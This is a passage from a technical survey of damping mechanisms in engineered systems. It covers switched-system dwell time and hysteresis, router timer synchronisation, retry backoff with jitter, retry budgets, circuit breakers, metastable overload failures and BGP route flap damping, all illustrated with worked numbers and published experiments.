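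### How rare switching has to be

Some controllers switch between modes, each with its own rule. Switching can be unsafe even when each mode works well alone. For example, two machines might share work. In the first mode, machine A finishes all the work it has while machine B transfers its backlog to A, which doubles the work transferred. In the second mode the roles are reversed. If B has a backlog of 10, the first mode turns it into 20 at A after one step and clears it after two. Either mode, left alone, clears everything in two steps. But if the controller changes mode at every step, the backlog is transferred again before either machine can clear it, and it grows from 10 to 20, then 40, then 80.

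A minimum stay of two steps in each mode cures this, and engineers call such a minimum a dwell time. It is a cooldown on switching. Hespanha and Morse, in *Stability of Switched Systems with Average Dwell-Time*, prove that the minimum need not hold every time, provided that switches are rare enough on average. Their condition is that the number of switches N between any two times s and t satisfies

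N(s, t) ≤ N₀ + (t − s)/τ

where τ is the average dwell time and N₀, the chatter bound, allows for bursts. With τ = 5 minutes and N₀ = 4, a controller may switch at most 16 times in any hour, and up to four of those switches may come in quick succession. For linear modes that all settle at some minimum rate, the theorem guarantees that a large enough τ makes the whole system settle, whatever N₀ is.

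Each mode can be given a Lyapunov function, which measures how far the system is from rest and falls steadily while that mode is active. At a switch, the new mode's function may be larger than the old one's by up to some factor μ. The system settles if the decay between switches outweighs these increases. Suppose the function halves every minute and μ is 8. Three minutes of decay offset the largest possible increase, so the system settles if switches are more than three minutes apart on average. In general, if the function decays exponentially at rate r, the system settles if the average time between switches exceeds ln(μ)/r.

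A burst of four switches can still multiply the measure by as much as 8⁴, or 4,096, before decay brings it back down. By the theorem, the system will settle eventually, but an operator who wants to limit the peak before then needs a small N₀ as well as a large τ.

An operator cannot always relax "at least five minutes" to "five minutes on average". *Converse Lyapunov Results for Stability of Switched Systems with Average Dwell-Time* (Della Rossa and Tanwani, 2024) gives a counterexample in which a value that is safe as a fixed minimum is unsafe as an average. The figure of ln(μ)/r is safe as an average too, because its derivation depends only on the number of switches. A fixed minimum that an engineer found by testing, or by studying how each mode behaves over exactly that time, is not guaranteed to be.

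A fixed minimum time between switches, called a dwell time, can also be dangerous. Hespanha and Morse consider a supervisor, a program that chooses among several candidate controllers for a process whose behavior is only roughly known. If it picks a bad candidate, a dwell time forces it to keep that candidate for the full period, and the state of some nonlinear processes can grow without limit before the period ends.

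Their alternative is hysteresis. The supervisor gives each candidate a running error score, in which older errors gradually lose weight, and switches only when the current candidate's score is at least 1 + h times the best one. It therefore replaces a clearly failing candidate quickly but doesn't switch between near-ties. Hespanha and Morse show that the resulting average dwell time is at least ln(1 + h)/(2λm), where m is the number of candidates and λ sets how fast old errors fade. With three candidates and λ = 0.05 per minute, requiring a factor of 2 guarantees an average of at least 2.3 minutes, and a factor of 4 guarantees at least 4.6. Doubling the guaranteed time requires squaring the factor, so guaranteeing a long average means passing up large improvements.

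The theorem is awkward to apply to controllers with different owners. N counts every switch in the system, whoever makes it. If four parties each switch every five minutes, the system switches every 75 seconds on average, so if the system needs an average of three minutes between switches, each party has to average twelve. The theorem also assumes that every mode is stable by itself. If the controllers overcorrect when all of them are active, that mode is unstable, and staying in it longer makes matters worse.

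### Taking turns and separating speeds

When three controllers each try to remove 80% of the same error at the same time, they overcorrect and the error keeps growing. If the same controllers, with the same settings, act in turn and each takes a new reading first, the first cuts an error of 10 to 2, the second to 0.4 and the third to 0.08.

Equal cooldowns do not make the three controllers take turns. If all three act at minute 0 and then wait five minutes, they all act again at minute 5, and the same runaway unfolds five times more slowly than with one-minute checks. Cooldowns that start at different times keep the controllers apart for a while, but after a long quiet period every cooldown has expired, and the next disturbance triggers all three at once. Shared defaults make equal cooldowns more likely, since two owners who leave their cloud settings at 300 seconds have the same cooldown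 without coordinating.

Unequal cooldowns work better. Suppose the three controllers wait 3, 4 and 5 minutes. Their first joint action still changes the error from 10 to −14, but they then act separately, and the error shrinks to −2.8 at minute 3, −0.56 at minute 4 and −0.112 at minute 5. When all three next act together, at minute 60, there is almost no error left to amplify.

In this example each correction takes effect at once. In a chemical plant a correction may take minutes to take full effect, and small differences in timing are not enough. In *Five Rules*, McMillan advises engineers to tune coupled loops so that their response times differ by more than a factor of five. The rule also covers cascades, in which one controller sets the target for another. The inner loop, which receives the target, should be the faster one. McMillan gives no derivation, but exponential decay makes the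 number plausible. A loop that removes its error at a rate proportional to the error remaining has 37% left after one time constant (the usual measure of its speed) and 0.7% after five. By the time the slow loop makes its next significant move, the fast one has practically finished, so it behaves like part of the equipment that the slow loop controls.

The rule causes longer delays as the number of loops grows. If the fastest loop responds in one minute, the next needs five, the third 25 and the fourth 125, so the fourth loop's owner waits more than two hours for a correction. In a plant, one engineer can decide which loop should be fast, but competing sellers or neighbouring network operators have nobody to make that decision, and each would rather be the fast one.

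### Routers that fall into step

Even controllers that start out of step may fall into step over time. Routers, which forward Internet traffic, regularly send each other messages about the routes they offer. Floyd and Jacobson began the study they describe in *The Synchronization of Periodic Routing Messages* (1994) after an observation at the Lawrence Berkeley Laboratory in 1988. The routers on a local network each sent a message every 120 seconds, and within hours of a restart after a failure, they were all sending at the same moment.

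In Floyd and Jacobson's model, routers form clusters because a router whose timer expires prepares its own message and processes any that arrive meanwhile before it resets the timer. Suppose each message takes 0.11 seconds to prepare or process. If router B's timer expires while router A is still preparing its message, each router must prepare its own message and process the other's. Both finish 0.22 seconds after A began and reset their timers at the same moment, so they now form a cluster.

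Clusters grow because their cycles are longer than a lone router's. Each router in a cluster of ten has to process ten messages before it resets its timer. If each timer varies randomly by up to 0.1 seconds either way, then by the paper's formula a cluster of ten slips about 0.9 seconds later each round relative to a lone router, while a cluster of two slips by less than 0.1 seconds. Eventually the cluster reaches the next router and absorbs it, which makes the cluster slip faster.

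Random variation in the timers helps break up clusters of synchronized routers. A router escapes its cluster if its timer expires early enough for it to finish its own message and reset before any other message arrives. If each timer varies randomly by up to R seconds either way and processing a message takes c seconds, the chance that the first router in a cluster of i escapes in a given round is about (1 − c/2R)ⁱ. When R is small, this chance falls steeply as the cluster grows.

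| Routers in the cluster | Chance of an escape per round, R = 0.1 s | Chance of an escape per round, R = 1.1 s |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 20% | 90% |
| 5 | 1.8% | 77% |
| 20 | about 1 in 9 million | 36% |

With R at 0.1 seconds, a full cluster of 20 would thus take more than 30 years on average to lose a single member. In one simulation with these values, 20 routers that started at random times all synchronized in little more than a day. In another, with different random numbers, clusters of up to five formed and broke up over the same period.

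The change from disorder to full synchrony is abrupt. In Floyd and Jacobson's simplified mathematical model, it happens at about 9 routers when R is 0.11 seconds and at about 22 when R is 0.3 seconds. Below that threshold the routers are almost always out of step, but adding a single router can put them almost always in step. A test on a small network therefore won't reveal that a larger one would synchronize. The exact thresholds are less reliable than the finding that the change is abrupt, because the simplified model overestimated the simulated times by a factor of two or three.

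Floyd and Jacobson found that a random component ten times the processing time breaks up clusters quickly over a wide range of conditions. They call the amount of randomness needed surprisingly large, and put the minimum at about a second for routers that needed 300 milliseconds per message. That is large compared with the accidental variation in a computer's timing, but 1.1 seconds is less than 1% of a two-minute cycle. As a remedy for any conditions, they suggest drawing each interval at random between 0.5 and 1.5 times the normal period. They add that this does not affect how the routers eventually agree on routes.

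The other remedy is a timer that keeps running however busy the router is. This removes the coupling, but it also removes the routers' way of falling out of sync, so routers that start together after a power cut stay together. A random delay drawn once at start-up, followed by identical fixed intervals, spreads the routers out at first but cannot restore the spread if coupling or a shared event destroys it. Drawing a new random delay each round avoids both problems.

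It is less clear how often this mechanism caused trouble on the real Internet. In 1992 Floyd and Jacobson measured packet losses of at least 3% on paths from Berkeley to Harvard and MIT, and in one run to MIT the losses occurred at 90-second intervals. These losses happened because routers stopped forwarding traffic while they processed large routing messages, and there was no direct evidence that synchrony contributed. Some routers reset their timers before preparing a message, so the model does not apply to them. However, cooldowns can have the same coupling if they start only when an action is complete and one controller's actions slow down another's.

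### The price of spreading actions out

Suppose n controllers would all act at time 0, but each instead waits a random time, chosen uniformly between 0 and W seconds. Over that window, their average rate is n/W actions per second, and their average delay is W/2 seconds. The product of the two is n/2, whatever W is, so halving the average rate doubles the average delay.

The 1,000 programs that spread their retries over ten seconds wait five seconds on average. Because the delays are random, the number of retries in any one second typically varies by 9 or 10 around the average of 100, and the busiest of the ten seconds has about 115. A central schedule could give each program an exact slot, but random delays require no communication, and a server with 20% spare capacity could usually handle the load.

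Whether the average five-second delay is a real loss depends on the server. If the server can handle 100 requests a second and queue the rest, the last of 1,000 simultaneous requests waits ten seconds and the average one waits five. Random delay then makes the programs wait about as long as queueing would, but before they send their requests instead of in the server's queue. If the server can handle 500 a second, a two-second window would have been enough, and the ten-second window wastes four seconds on average. A program that lost its connection alone also waits five seconds on average, for no benefit. The programs usually know neither n nor the server's capacity, so W is a guess, and retry rules often widen the window after each failure for that reason.

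Random delays make the three controllers that each remove 80% of an error come close to taking turns. Suppose a correction takes half a minute to appear in the others' readings, and each controller acts at a random moment in every five-minute round. The error grows only if all three act within the same half minute. Ignoring overlaps between rounds, this happens in 2.8% of rounds, and the error shrinks in the rest. However, each correction waits two and a half minutes on average, so a service whose demand rises by 2 servers a minute is short 5 more servers by the time the average controller acts. The calculation also assumes that each controller draws one delay and keeps to it, since a controller that submits duplicate requests can act on whichever comes up first.

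## Simulations and load tests of retry rules

A random delay changes when retries arrive but not how many there are, and their number alone can keep a server overloaded. When a server has more requests than it can handle, it answers some late and refuses others. Its clients, the programs that call it, treat both as failures and resend the requests. The extra requests lengthen the queue, more answers come late, and the clients retry more.

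### How retries multiply across layers

Many online services consist of layers. A shop's website might call a catalogue service, which calls a stock service, which calls a database. Suppose the database stops answering and each of the three layers above it makes up to four attempts. The website calls the catalogue service four times, each of those calls leads to four calls to the stock service, and each of those leads to four calls to the database. One customer's click can therefore cause 4 × 4 × 4 = 64 calls to the failing database.

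Retries multiply calls much less while the database still answers some of them. If each call fails independently with probability p and a layer makes up to n retries, it makes 1 + p + p² + … + pⁿ calls on average. Mehan and Saluja (2026), in *Retry Amplification in Distributed Systems*, call this number the retry amplification factor. With three retries and half of all calls failing, it is 1.875. For three layers they multiply the factors and get an upper bound of 6.6, which assumes that half of the calls fail at every layer. If only the database fails at that rate, the stock service's four attempts all fail only one time in 16, so the layers above seldom retry and the database receives about 2 calls per click. At a failure rate of 90% it receives about 10, and at 99% about 47. Layered retries add little load when faults are occasional but a great deal when almost every call fails, as happens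 under overload.

### Brooker's simulation of backoff and jitter

Marc Brooker, an engineer at AWS, Amazon's cloud business, published an influential simulation of retry timing in *Exponential Backoff And Jitter* (2015). It models clients competing to update a single database row under optimistic concurrency control. Hackaday's *jittery back off to speed up* (2018) explains that, under this method, a writer does its work without locking the data, checks for a collision before committing the result, and starts again if another writer got there first. In the case that Bellani quotes from Brooker in *A simple way to deal with the principal threat to scalability*, many clients start at the same time and try to update the same row, and one succeeds in each round.

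Backoff alone does badly when clients start together. Suppose ten clients call a server that can handle one call per second. If they retry every second, they make 10 calls, then 9, then 8, and finish after nine seconds and 55 calls. With backoff waits of 1, 2, 4 and more seconds, they still retry at the same times and make 55 calls, but the last client succeeds only after 511 seconds. If the nine clients that fail at the start each choose one of the next 16 seconds at random instead, they occupy seven different seconds on average, so seven succeed and two have to try again. The total is about 21 calls in roughly half a minute. Real networks add some randomness, so plain backoff is rarely this bad.

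Brooker compared three ways of adding jitter. Redisson's *Exponential Backoff and Jitter in Java*, a software vendor's guide, gives their formulas. In the table, E is the usual exponential wait, base × 2^attempt, up to a fixed cap. The example uses a base of 1 second, an E of 8 seconds and a previous wait of 4 seconds.

| Variant | Wait before the next attempt | Range in the example | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
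| No jitter | E | 8 s | 8 s |
| Full jitter | Random between 0 and E | 0–8 s | 4 s |
| Equal jitter | E/2 plus a random amount between 0 and E/2 | 4–8 s | 6 s |
| Decorrelated jitter | Random between the base and three times the previous wait, up to the cap | 1–12 s | 6.5 s |

Brooker called backoff without jitter "the clear loser". According to tianpan.co's *the thundering herd behind your 429s* (2026), it did so much worse than the other variants that he left it off the comparison charts, and full jitter did best on server load and completion time combined. Full jitter spreads clients over all of E, but a client may draw a wait close to zero. Equal jitter guarantees a wait of at least E/2 but crowds the clients into half the time.

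AWS has since built the method into most of its client libraries. Other programmers have been slower to adopt it. Mehan and Saluja searched 200 popular Python projects and found 113 retry configurations in production code, of which 35 retried with no delay and only one randomised its delay. Their search covered only one language and missed retry logic in about a third of the projects where it reported none, so the exact share is uncertain. Even the sample code in AWS's *Retry with backoff pattern* doubles its waits without randomising them, although AWS's *REL05-BP03 Control and limit retry calls* (2022) warns that backoff alone leaves retries in clusters.

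### Open and closed arrivals

In Brooker's contention model, each client has one update to make and no new clients arrive, but many services face a different pattern. Engineers call arrivals closed when a fixed number of clients each finish one request before sending the next, and open when new requests keep coming whether or not the server has answered earlier ones.

Suppose a server can handle 100 requests a second. If 200 clients each send a request every second, backoff that stretches the interval to two seconds cuts the load to 100 requests a second. If instead 120 new clients arrive every second and each sends one request, the backlog grows by 20 requests a second. Longer waits between retries cannot stop this, because backoff does not delay a client's first request.

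*What is Backoff For?* (Brooker, 2022) argues that backoff works well against spikes that last about as long as clients are willing to wait, since the postponed requests arrive when the server has room for them. In a longer overload with open arrivals, backoff only moves the work later, and the postponed retries form a hidden queue that may delay the recovery.

He tested the argument by simulating a long overload in which clients made up to three retries, with and without backoff. Backoff greatly reduced the extra traffic when a limited number of clients worked through their requests one at a time, but it had almost no effect when there were a very large number of independent clients. A single program can act like many independent clients if it starts a new thread for every call and never waits for the earlier ones.

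An older load test, Cooperative Computing Lab's *Exponential Backoff in Distributed Systems*, fits the closed case, with groups of clients submitting batch jobs to one queue. With simple fixed retries, throughput fell to zero at about 400 clients, while exponential backoff modelled on Ethernet's kept it high. This is good evidence for batch jobs but probably overstates what backoff would do for a public website.

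### Retry budgets and circuit breakers

For long overloads, Brooker recommends limiting the number of retries as well as spacing them out. A retry budget caps retries as a share of all traffic. One way to build it is a token bucket, in which each first attempt adds a tenth of a token and each retry uses a whole one. The client does not retry when the bucket is empty, so in the long run retries add at most 10% to the load.

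A limit on retries per call is weaker than a retry budget because, as *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) points out, it still permits a storm when many calls fail together. In the three-layer shop, four attempts per layer allow 64 database calls per click. With a 10% retry budget in each layer, the long-run average is at most 1.1³, or about 1.33, database calls per click.

The budget also blocks useful retries when the fault is unrelated to load. Suppose a server has plenty of spare capacity but half of all calls fail at random. Allowing up to four attempts per call would get 94% of calls through. Under a 10% budget, 500 of every 1,000 calls fail at first, but only 100 retries are allowed. Half of those retries succeed, so only 55% of calls get through, and the 39-percentage-point difference is false suppression.

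A client-side circuit breaker is a kill threshold that makes the client stop calling a service for a set time when the share of failed calls passes a limit. During that time, the client reports errors at once. AWS recommends this for lasting faults, where further attempts would only keep users waiting. However, the breaker blocks both first attempts and retries. Suppose a service stores its records on ten machines and five of them fail. A client that sends 100 calls a second trips its breaker at 50% failures and stops calling for 30 seconds. It withholds 3,000 calls, about 1,500 of which would have reached a working machine. Separate breakers for each machine would avoid this loss, but only if the client knows which machine holds which record.

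Mehan and Saluja compared these tools in a simulated chain of five services, each with a capacity of 1,000 requests a second and a normal load of 500. The standard rule allowed three retries, with backoff and jitter. Their own retry budget shrank as failures increased, and an overloaded service could also signal its overload to the layers above it. The table shows the share of requests that succeeded, averaged over 100 runs.

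| Retry rule | One service fails half its requests | Two services slow down | Three services fail 60% of requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| No retries | 71.7% | 65.4% | 55.4% |
| Standard retries | 61.0% | 55.1% | 41.5% |
| Shrinking budget | 70.8% | 64.4% | 54.9% |

A circuit breaker that tripped at a 50% failure rate did about as well as the budget. Neither did better than making no retries, so in these scenarios both tools helped only by preventing retries.

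Overload doesn't easily explain the result for a single faulty service, because even by the amplification formula, retries would raise its load to only about 940 requests a second, below its capacity. Mehan and Saluja attribute the loss to retries taking queue places and processing time from new requests, so the loss may depend on how their simulator handles queues. Their formula predicted up to ten times the normal load, but the simulation produced at most 1.34 times, mainly because full queues turned requests away.

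### Retries and autoscalers in load tests

Retries can also inflate an autoscaler's estimate of demand, which is based on the number of requests. Tavori, Bremler-Barr and colleagues tested this on two AWS services in *RetryGuard* (2025). Programs on Lambda, which starts new copies almost instantly, wrote to DynamoDB, a database that adjusts its capacity more slowly. Five minutes into the test, the researchers raised the traffic by 200%. Lambda kept up, but the database took nearly 20 minutes to stabilise, and at the worst point the average Lambda request took about 20 times longer than usual. The database ended up with capacity for 448 requests a second when it needed 383. When the researchers repeated the test without retries, the excess delays and surplus capacity disappeared.

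They then compared three AWS retry policies with their own tool, RetryGuard. It turns off retries when the share of rejected requests stays above a threshold for a set time, and turns them back on when the share stays below it. Unlike a circuit breaker, it never blocks first attempts.

| Policy | Retries per request | Requests that failed | Relative cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legacy (backoff) | 2.09 | 19.8% | 10.29 |
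| Standard (backoff with jitter) | 1.08 | 19.4% | 3.29 |
| Adaptive (token bucket) | 0.52 | 19.6% | 1.67 |
| RetryGuard | 0.05 | 18.8% | 1.00 |

The failure rates are almost equal because the database's capacity determined how many requests could succeed, so the retries mainly increased the cost. Tavori and colleagues got a similar result with an application on Kubernetes, where RetryGuard cut the peak number of running copies from 616 to 209 and the share of rejected requests from 5% to 4%.

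In tests with a shorter reaction interval, RetryGuard prevented over 90% of the unnecessary retries in a light overload. At normal load, however, the shorter interval raised the share of rejected requests from 1.0% to 5.3%, because the tool also switched retries off during brief faults that a second attempt would have overcome.

### Metastable failure

A metastable failure is an overload that continues after its trigger has gone. *Metastable Failures in the Wild* (Huang, Magnusson and colleagues, 2022) examines such failures in real outages and reproduces them in the laboratory. In its introductory example, a server that can handle 1,000 requests a second receives 700. Background work temporarily cuts its capacity to 600, requests time out, and retries double the load to 1,400. When the background work ends, capacity returns to 1,000, but the load is still 1,400.

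For their laboratory test, Huang and colleagues ran the database MongoDB on three machines. A client sent a steady stream of new requests, gave up on any attempt that took longer than 3 seconds and retried up to four times. The researchers then restricted the main machine's processor for a few seconds.

| Cut in processor capacity | Duration | Normal load, requests per second | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
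| 78% | 10 s | 6,200 | Recovered |
| 80% | 10 s | 6,200 | No recovery |
| 80% | 9 s | 6,200 | Recovered |
| 80% | 10 s | 4,200 | Recovered |

In the run that failed, the client's attempts rose to about 20,000 a second while successful requests fell to about 600 a second. The database did not recover during the rest of the 500-second run, even though its full processor capacity had been restored. A difference of one second in the length of the disturbance, or of two percentage points in processor capacity, determined whether the database recovered, so a test with a slightly milder disturbance would have missed the failure.

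Huang and colleagues also prove that, in their model, a system always recovers if its normal load is below 1/w of its capacity, where w is the most that retries can multiply the load. Allowing two retries makes w equal to 3, so the safe load is a third of capacity, and four retries lower it to a fifth. Most operators run their systems at higher loads than these because idle machines cost money.

A shorter queue can prevent the same failure. In *Analyzing Metastable Failures*, Isaacs, Alvaro and colleagues (2025) simulated a server that handles 10 requests a second and normally receives 5. Clients waited 5 seconds for an answer and retried up to five times. After a ten-minute surge to 15 requests a second, a server with room for 150 requests in its queue remained stuck, but one with room for 35 recovered. A full queue of 150 takes 15 seconds to clear, so the server works on requests that clients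 have already given up on. A queue of 35 takes 3.5 seconds, which is within the 5-second limit. The shorter queue turns away more requests during a surge, including some that could have succeeded after a longer wait.

Isaacs and colleagues reproduced the failure with the longer queue on real cloud machines running a dummy service. Retries made up a 20% larger share of the traffic there than in the simulation, and they had not yet found out why. They report that engineers who run services put little trust in any such result until a stress test on the actual service confirms it.

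Backoff can also prevent a metastable failure, even with open arrivals, if the server can handle the new requests without the retries. *Characterizing Metastable Faults and Failures* (Farahbakhsh, Lu and colleagues, 2026) models a server that handles 35 requests per time step and receives 30 new ones. When clients retried every four steps until they got an answer, a large enough surge made the backlog grow without limit. Exponential backoff removed the failure. An unanswered request produces 250 retries in 1,000 steps at the fixed interval, but only seven if the wait starts at four steps and doubles each time. This is compatible with Brooker's argument because the long overload in this model consists of retries, not new requests. Farahbakhsh and colleagues prefer having the server handle first attempts before retries, which removes the failure without making clients wait longer.

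Zhang and Wang (2026), in *Cancellation Is Not Enough*, compared several remedies on vLLM, a program that runs large language models. New calls arrived at 0.6 times the system's capacity, except during a 107-second surge at 2.7 times capacity. Clients gave up after 120 seconds and retried up to three times, after a random wait (jitter) of 0.25 to 3 seconds. Without retries, service on the main test model recovered eight to nine minutes after the surge. With retries, the system completed none of the calls that arrived in the twelve minutes after the surge. Up to four attempts per call can raise the load from 0.6 to 2.4 times capacity, and a few seconds of jitter do little to reduce it.

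Zhang and Wang found that cancelling the work on a call when its client gives up let 13–38% of the later calls through but did not restore service in any run. Retries waited so long in the queue that the system typically started on them less than half a second before they timed out.

In Zhang and Wang's tests, a retry budget of 10% restored service on all three models, but many calls from the surge never got an answer. Coalescing, which attaches a retry to the attempt already in progress, also restored service, and every call from the surge onwards eventually got an answer. When they combined coalescing with immediate cancellation on the main test model, the system no longer recovered, because cancellation removed the work that a retry could have joined. With a ten-second cooldown before cancellation, the system recovered again.

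### Clients that obey the rule

In these tests, the clients follow the retry rule the experimenter gave them. When Zhang and Wang's budget blocks a retry, for example, the client receives a wait time and either waits that long or gives up. Another company's client might retry immediately. None of the experiments allows client owners to change their settings after they notice that a damping tool is blocking their requests.

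Client owners may have a reason to raise their retry limits. *Prioritizing Microservice Requests via Retries* (2026) simulates two groups of clients that share one overloaded server and have different retry limits. The group with the higher limit loses far fewer requests than the other. The paper proposes this as a way to favour important traffic, but it also means that a client can gain at the others' expense by raising its own limit. Brooker (2021) notes that extra retries also lower the error rate in normal operation, so they look like an improvement to an engineer who reviews that figure each week, even though they make a retry storm more likely.

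Clients can also break the rule by accident. According to tianpan.co, some teams wrap a library that already retries with jitter in their own simple retry loop, which brings back the synchronised retries the library had prevented.

The remedies differ in how much they depend on the clients. A budget inside the client works only while the client's owner keeps it, and a server can put first attempts ahead of retries only if clients do not disguise retries as new requests. A queue limit on the server applies to every client, but its effect still depends on their settings. In the example from Isaacs and colleagues, the 35-place queue works because requests wait at most 3.5 seconds, less than the clients' 5-second time limit. If the clients' owners cut that limit to 2 seconds to detect faults sooner, requests in a full queue would again expire before the server reached them. With up to six attempts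 per request, the clients could then send 30 requests a second to a server that handles 10, enough to keep the queue full after the surge had ended.

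## Measurements of route flap damping on the Internet

Internet routers can temporarily ignore a route that changes too often. Engineers call this route flap damping, and it is probably the best-measured damping tool. Unlike most of the retry tests above, these measurements cover networks with many owners, none of whom can set the others' rules. At first, operators credited damping with keeping the Internet stable, but researchers then found that it also cut off destinations that had failed only once.

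### How routes spread, and why they flap

The Internet consists of tens of thousands of separately run networks, which use the Border Gateway Protocol (BGP) to exchange routes. A network announces to its neighbours which blocks of addresses, called prefixes, it can deliver traffic to. Each neighbour adds itself to the path and passes the announcement on. When a router loses its best route to a prefix, it announces the next best or, if it has none left, sends a withdrawal. Each router has only the paths its neighbours have announced, not a map of the whole Internet.

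A route flaps when it repeatedly changes, or repeatedly disappears and returns. *Route Flap Damping Made Usable*, by Pelsser, Maennel and colleagues, lists faulty hardware, resets of the connection between two routers and policy changes among the causes. One unstable cable can trigger messages to every router that carries the full list of routes. According to RIPE, a forum of European network operators, the load from these messages became a serious problem in the early 1990s. Overloaded routers failed to process other updates or dropped traffic, which caused more instability, and some could crash repeatedly. Engineers developed route flap damping in 1993 to break this loop, and it became an Internet standard, RFC 2439, in 1998.

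BGP also has a cooldown, which by default is 30 seconds between announcements to the same neighbour. The cooldown merges changes that occur within seconds of each other, while damping deals with instability that lasts minutes or hours.

### The penalty rule

A router with damping keeps a penalty score for each prefix from each neighbour. By default, a Cisco router adds 1,000 points for a withdrawal, 500 for a change of path, and nothing for a new announcement after a withdrawal. The penalty halves every 15 minutes. When it exceeds the suppress threshold of 2,000, the router stops using the route and stops passing it on. It accepts the route again when the penalty falls below the reuse threshold of 750. The two thresholds are a form of hysteresis, and the time the route stays suppressed is a cooldown that gets longer the more unstable the route has been.

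In symbols, a penalty p decays to p·2^(−t/15) after t minutes without further changes. Suppose a neighbour withdraws and restores a route three times, at intervals of two minutes:

1. The first withdrawal brings the penalty to 1,000.
2. Two minutes later it has decayed to 912, and the second withdrawal raises it to 1,912.
3. After another two minutes it has decayed to 1,743, and the third withdrawal raises it to 2,743, so the router suppresses the route.
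4. The penalty then needs 15·log₂(2,743/750), or about 28 minutes, to fall to 750.

By the same formula, every suppression lasts at least 21 minutes. The default maximum is an hour, which corresponds to a penalty of 12,000. That is 16 times the reuse threshold, so the penalty takes four half-lives to decay to the threshold.

Under this rule, a router does not suppress a route that flaps slowly. If a route disappears exactly every 15 minutes, its penalty after each withdrawal goes from 1,000 to 1,500 to 1,750 and approaches 2,000 without exceeding it. If it disappears every ten minutes, the third withdrawal brings the penalty to 2,027 and the router suppresses it. For a router next to an unstable cable, this is a reasonable way to separate occasional faults from persistent ones.

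### How one failure becomes four flaps

In 1998 an engineer named Panigl observed that a single withdrawal and re-announcement of a route in Europe had led to suppression in North America, as Zhang, Pei and colleagues recount in *Timer Interaction in Route Flap Damping*. Mao, Govindan and colleagues explained the effect in *Route Flap Damping Exacerbates Internet Routing Convergence* (2002).

In their main example, five routers are all connected to one another. Router 1 has the only link to the destination, and a sixth router, X, is connected only to router 5. When the link fails, router 1 sends a withdrawal to the other four. Router 5 still has stored routes through routers 2, 3 and 4, but no information that they all depend on the failed link, so it selects the route through router 2 and announces it to X. Routers 2, 3 and 4 do much the same, and for about a minute they all announce routes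 to each other that no longer work. Each new message rules out some of these routes, until none are left. Engineers call this path exploration, and it is normal in BGP.

The table shows the messages that X receives from router 5. The penalties follow from Cisco's defaults.

| Time | Message from router 5 | Penalty at X |
|---|---|---|
| 0 s | New path: 5, 2, 1 | 500 |
| 30 s | New path: 5, 2, 3, 1 | 989 |
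| 60 s | New path: 5, 3, 4, 2, 1 | 1,466 |
| Just after 60 s | Withdrawal | 2,466 |

A single failure has taken the penalty over 2,000, so X suppresses the route. Mao and colleagues say the suppression lasts at least 15 minutes, and by the decay formula it lasts nearly 26. If a technician repairs the link after two minutes, the other routers can use it at once, but X ignores announcements of the restored route for more than 20 minutes and has no other way to reach the destination.

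Juniper routers have a higher threshold than Cisco's, 3,000, but also add 1,000 points for a re-announcement. The four messages alone don't take the penalty over this threshold, but if the link returns quickly, the announcement of its return does. The operators' recommendations of the time didn't help either, because they advised against suppressing a route before its fourth flap, and X counts exactly four.

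Router 5 cannot simply discard every route that passes through router 1. A network may withdraw its direct route from one neighbour for policy reasons while indirect routes through it remain valid, and a withdrawal doesn't include the reason.

### How long the suppression lasts

Mao and colleagues simulated withdrawing a route once and re-announcing it 500 seconds later in networks of up to 20 fully connected routers. Without damping, every router attached to the network had a usable route again within 30 seconds. With damping, the slowest router took more than half an hour in a network of ten and up to an hour in the largest networks.

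A fully connected network is an extreme case, so they also simulated a fragment of the real Internet. Damping suppressed the restored route in 11 of 50 runs and raised the average recovery time from 1.7 to 243 seconds. Since the other 39 runs recovered almost immediately, the 11 with suppression must have taken about 18 minutes on average.

Shortening BGP's other cooldown, the wait between announcements, from 30 seconds to 5 made matters worse. Damping suppressed the route in 26 of the 50 runs, and recovery took 558 seconds on average. The longer wait merges several steps of the search into one message, so the next router counts fewer flaps. An operator who shortens the wait to spread news faster may therefore slow recovery by triggering damping on someone else's router.

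Network size does not reliably predict the risk of suppression. In a chain of routers that all connect to one central router, recovery times rose with network size up to seven, then fell sharply, and suppression almost disappeared beyond twelve. The order in which messages happened to arrive determined whether the central router announced enough alternative routes to trigger suppression.

To see how often such searches occur in practice, Mao and colleagues examined one day of messages from each of two public archives. They looked for sequences of at least four announcements, each with a longer path than the last, followed by a withdrawal. They found 8,533 in one archive and 6,828 in the other. Any of these could have triggered damping in a router that used it, but the archives don't show how many did.

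The proposed repair, selective flap damping, uses the order of announcements to tell real flaps from searches. During a search, a router announces routes that it ranks progressively lower. When a link really flaps, the router switches back and forth between better and worse routes. Each announcement therefore includes the sender's ranking of the route, and the receiver counts a flap only when the direction of change reverses. The receiver delays the penalty for a withdrawal until the next announcement shows whether the withdrawal was part of a real flap.

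In simulations, selective damping removed the false suppressions from every network tested, and recovery was about as fast as without damping. However, a router needed up to eight more messages before it suppressed a route that really was flapping every 40 seconds. The ranking also has to come from the neighbour, and BGP does not normally pass it between networks, so an owner who wants to damp selectively depends on other owners to change their routers first.

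### Dampers that set each other off

In simulations by Zhang and colleagues, path exploration accounted for about 30% of the recovery time after a single flap. Most of the rest came from the dampers' effects on each other.

When a router's penalty for a route falls below 750, it starts using the route again and announces this to its neighbours. A neighbour that is still suppressing the route counts the announcement as another change and adds to its own penalty. This lengthens its wait, and when it eventually announces the route, it can prolong the wait at the next router. Zhang and colleagues call this secondary charging. In one example, a router seven steps away from the source suppressed a route after a single flap and would have accepted it again after about 2,000 seconds. But other routers sent announcements as they lifted their own suppressions, which kept raising the penalty, and the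 router accepted the route only after more than 5,000 seconds, or nearly an hour and a half. The one-hour limit didn't prevent this, because each new announcement extended the wait.

Routes that flap persistently do not suffer from this effect. After enough flaps, the router next to the unstable link suppresses the route, so it disappears from the rest of the network. When the timers on other routers expire, those routers have no route to announce, so they cannot prolong the delay for others. The recovery time then depends only on the router next to the fault, as the designers intended. Damping therefore worked as planned for persistently flapping routes, but not for the occasional failures it was meant to let through.

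Zhang and colleagues assumed that every router uses damping. Secondary charging should be rarer where few routers do, because it needs at least two damping routers on the same path. Their remedy is to label each message with the event that caused it, so that a router can recognise when many messages result from one failure. Like selective damping, this requires neighbours to cooperate.

All the routers in these examples follow their rule correctly. The rule treats each message as evidence of a new fault at the source. This assumption is nearly correct for the router next to the unstable link, and a test with two routers would confirm that damping works. Further away, most messages come from other routers trying alternative routes, so the damper treats the network's normal recovery as a fault. Extra connections make this worse because they give the routers more routes to try. A network whose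 owner had paid for several links to improve reliability was therefore more likely to be cut off after a brief failure.

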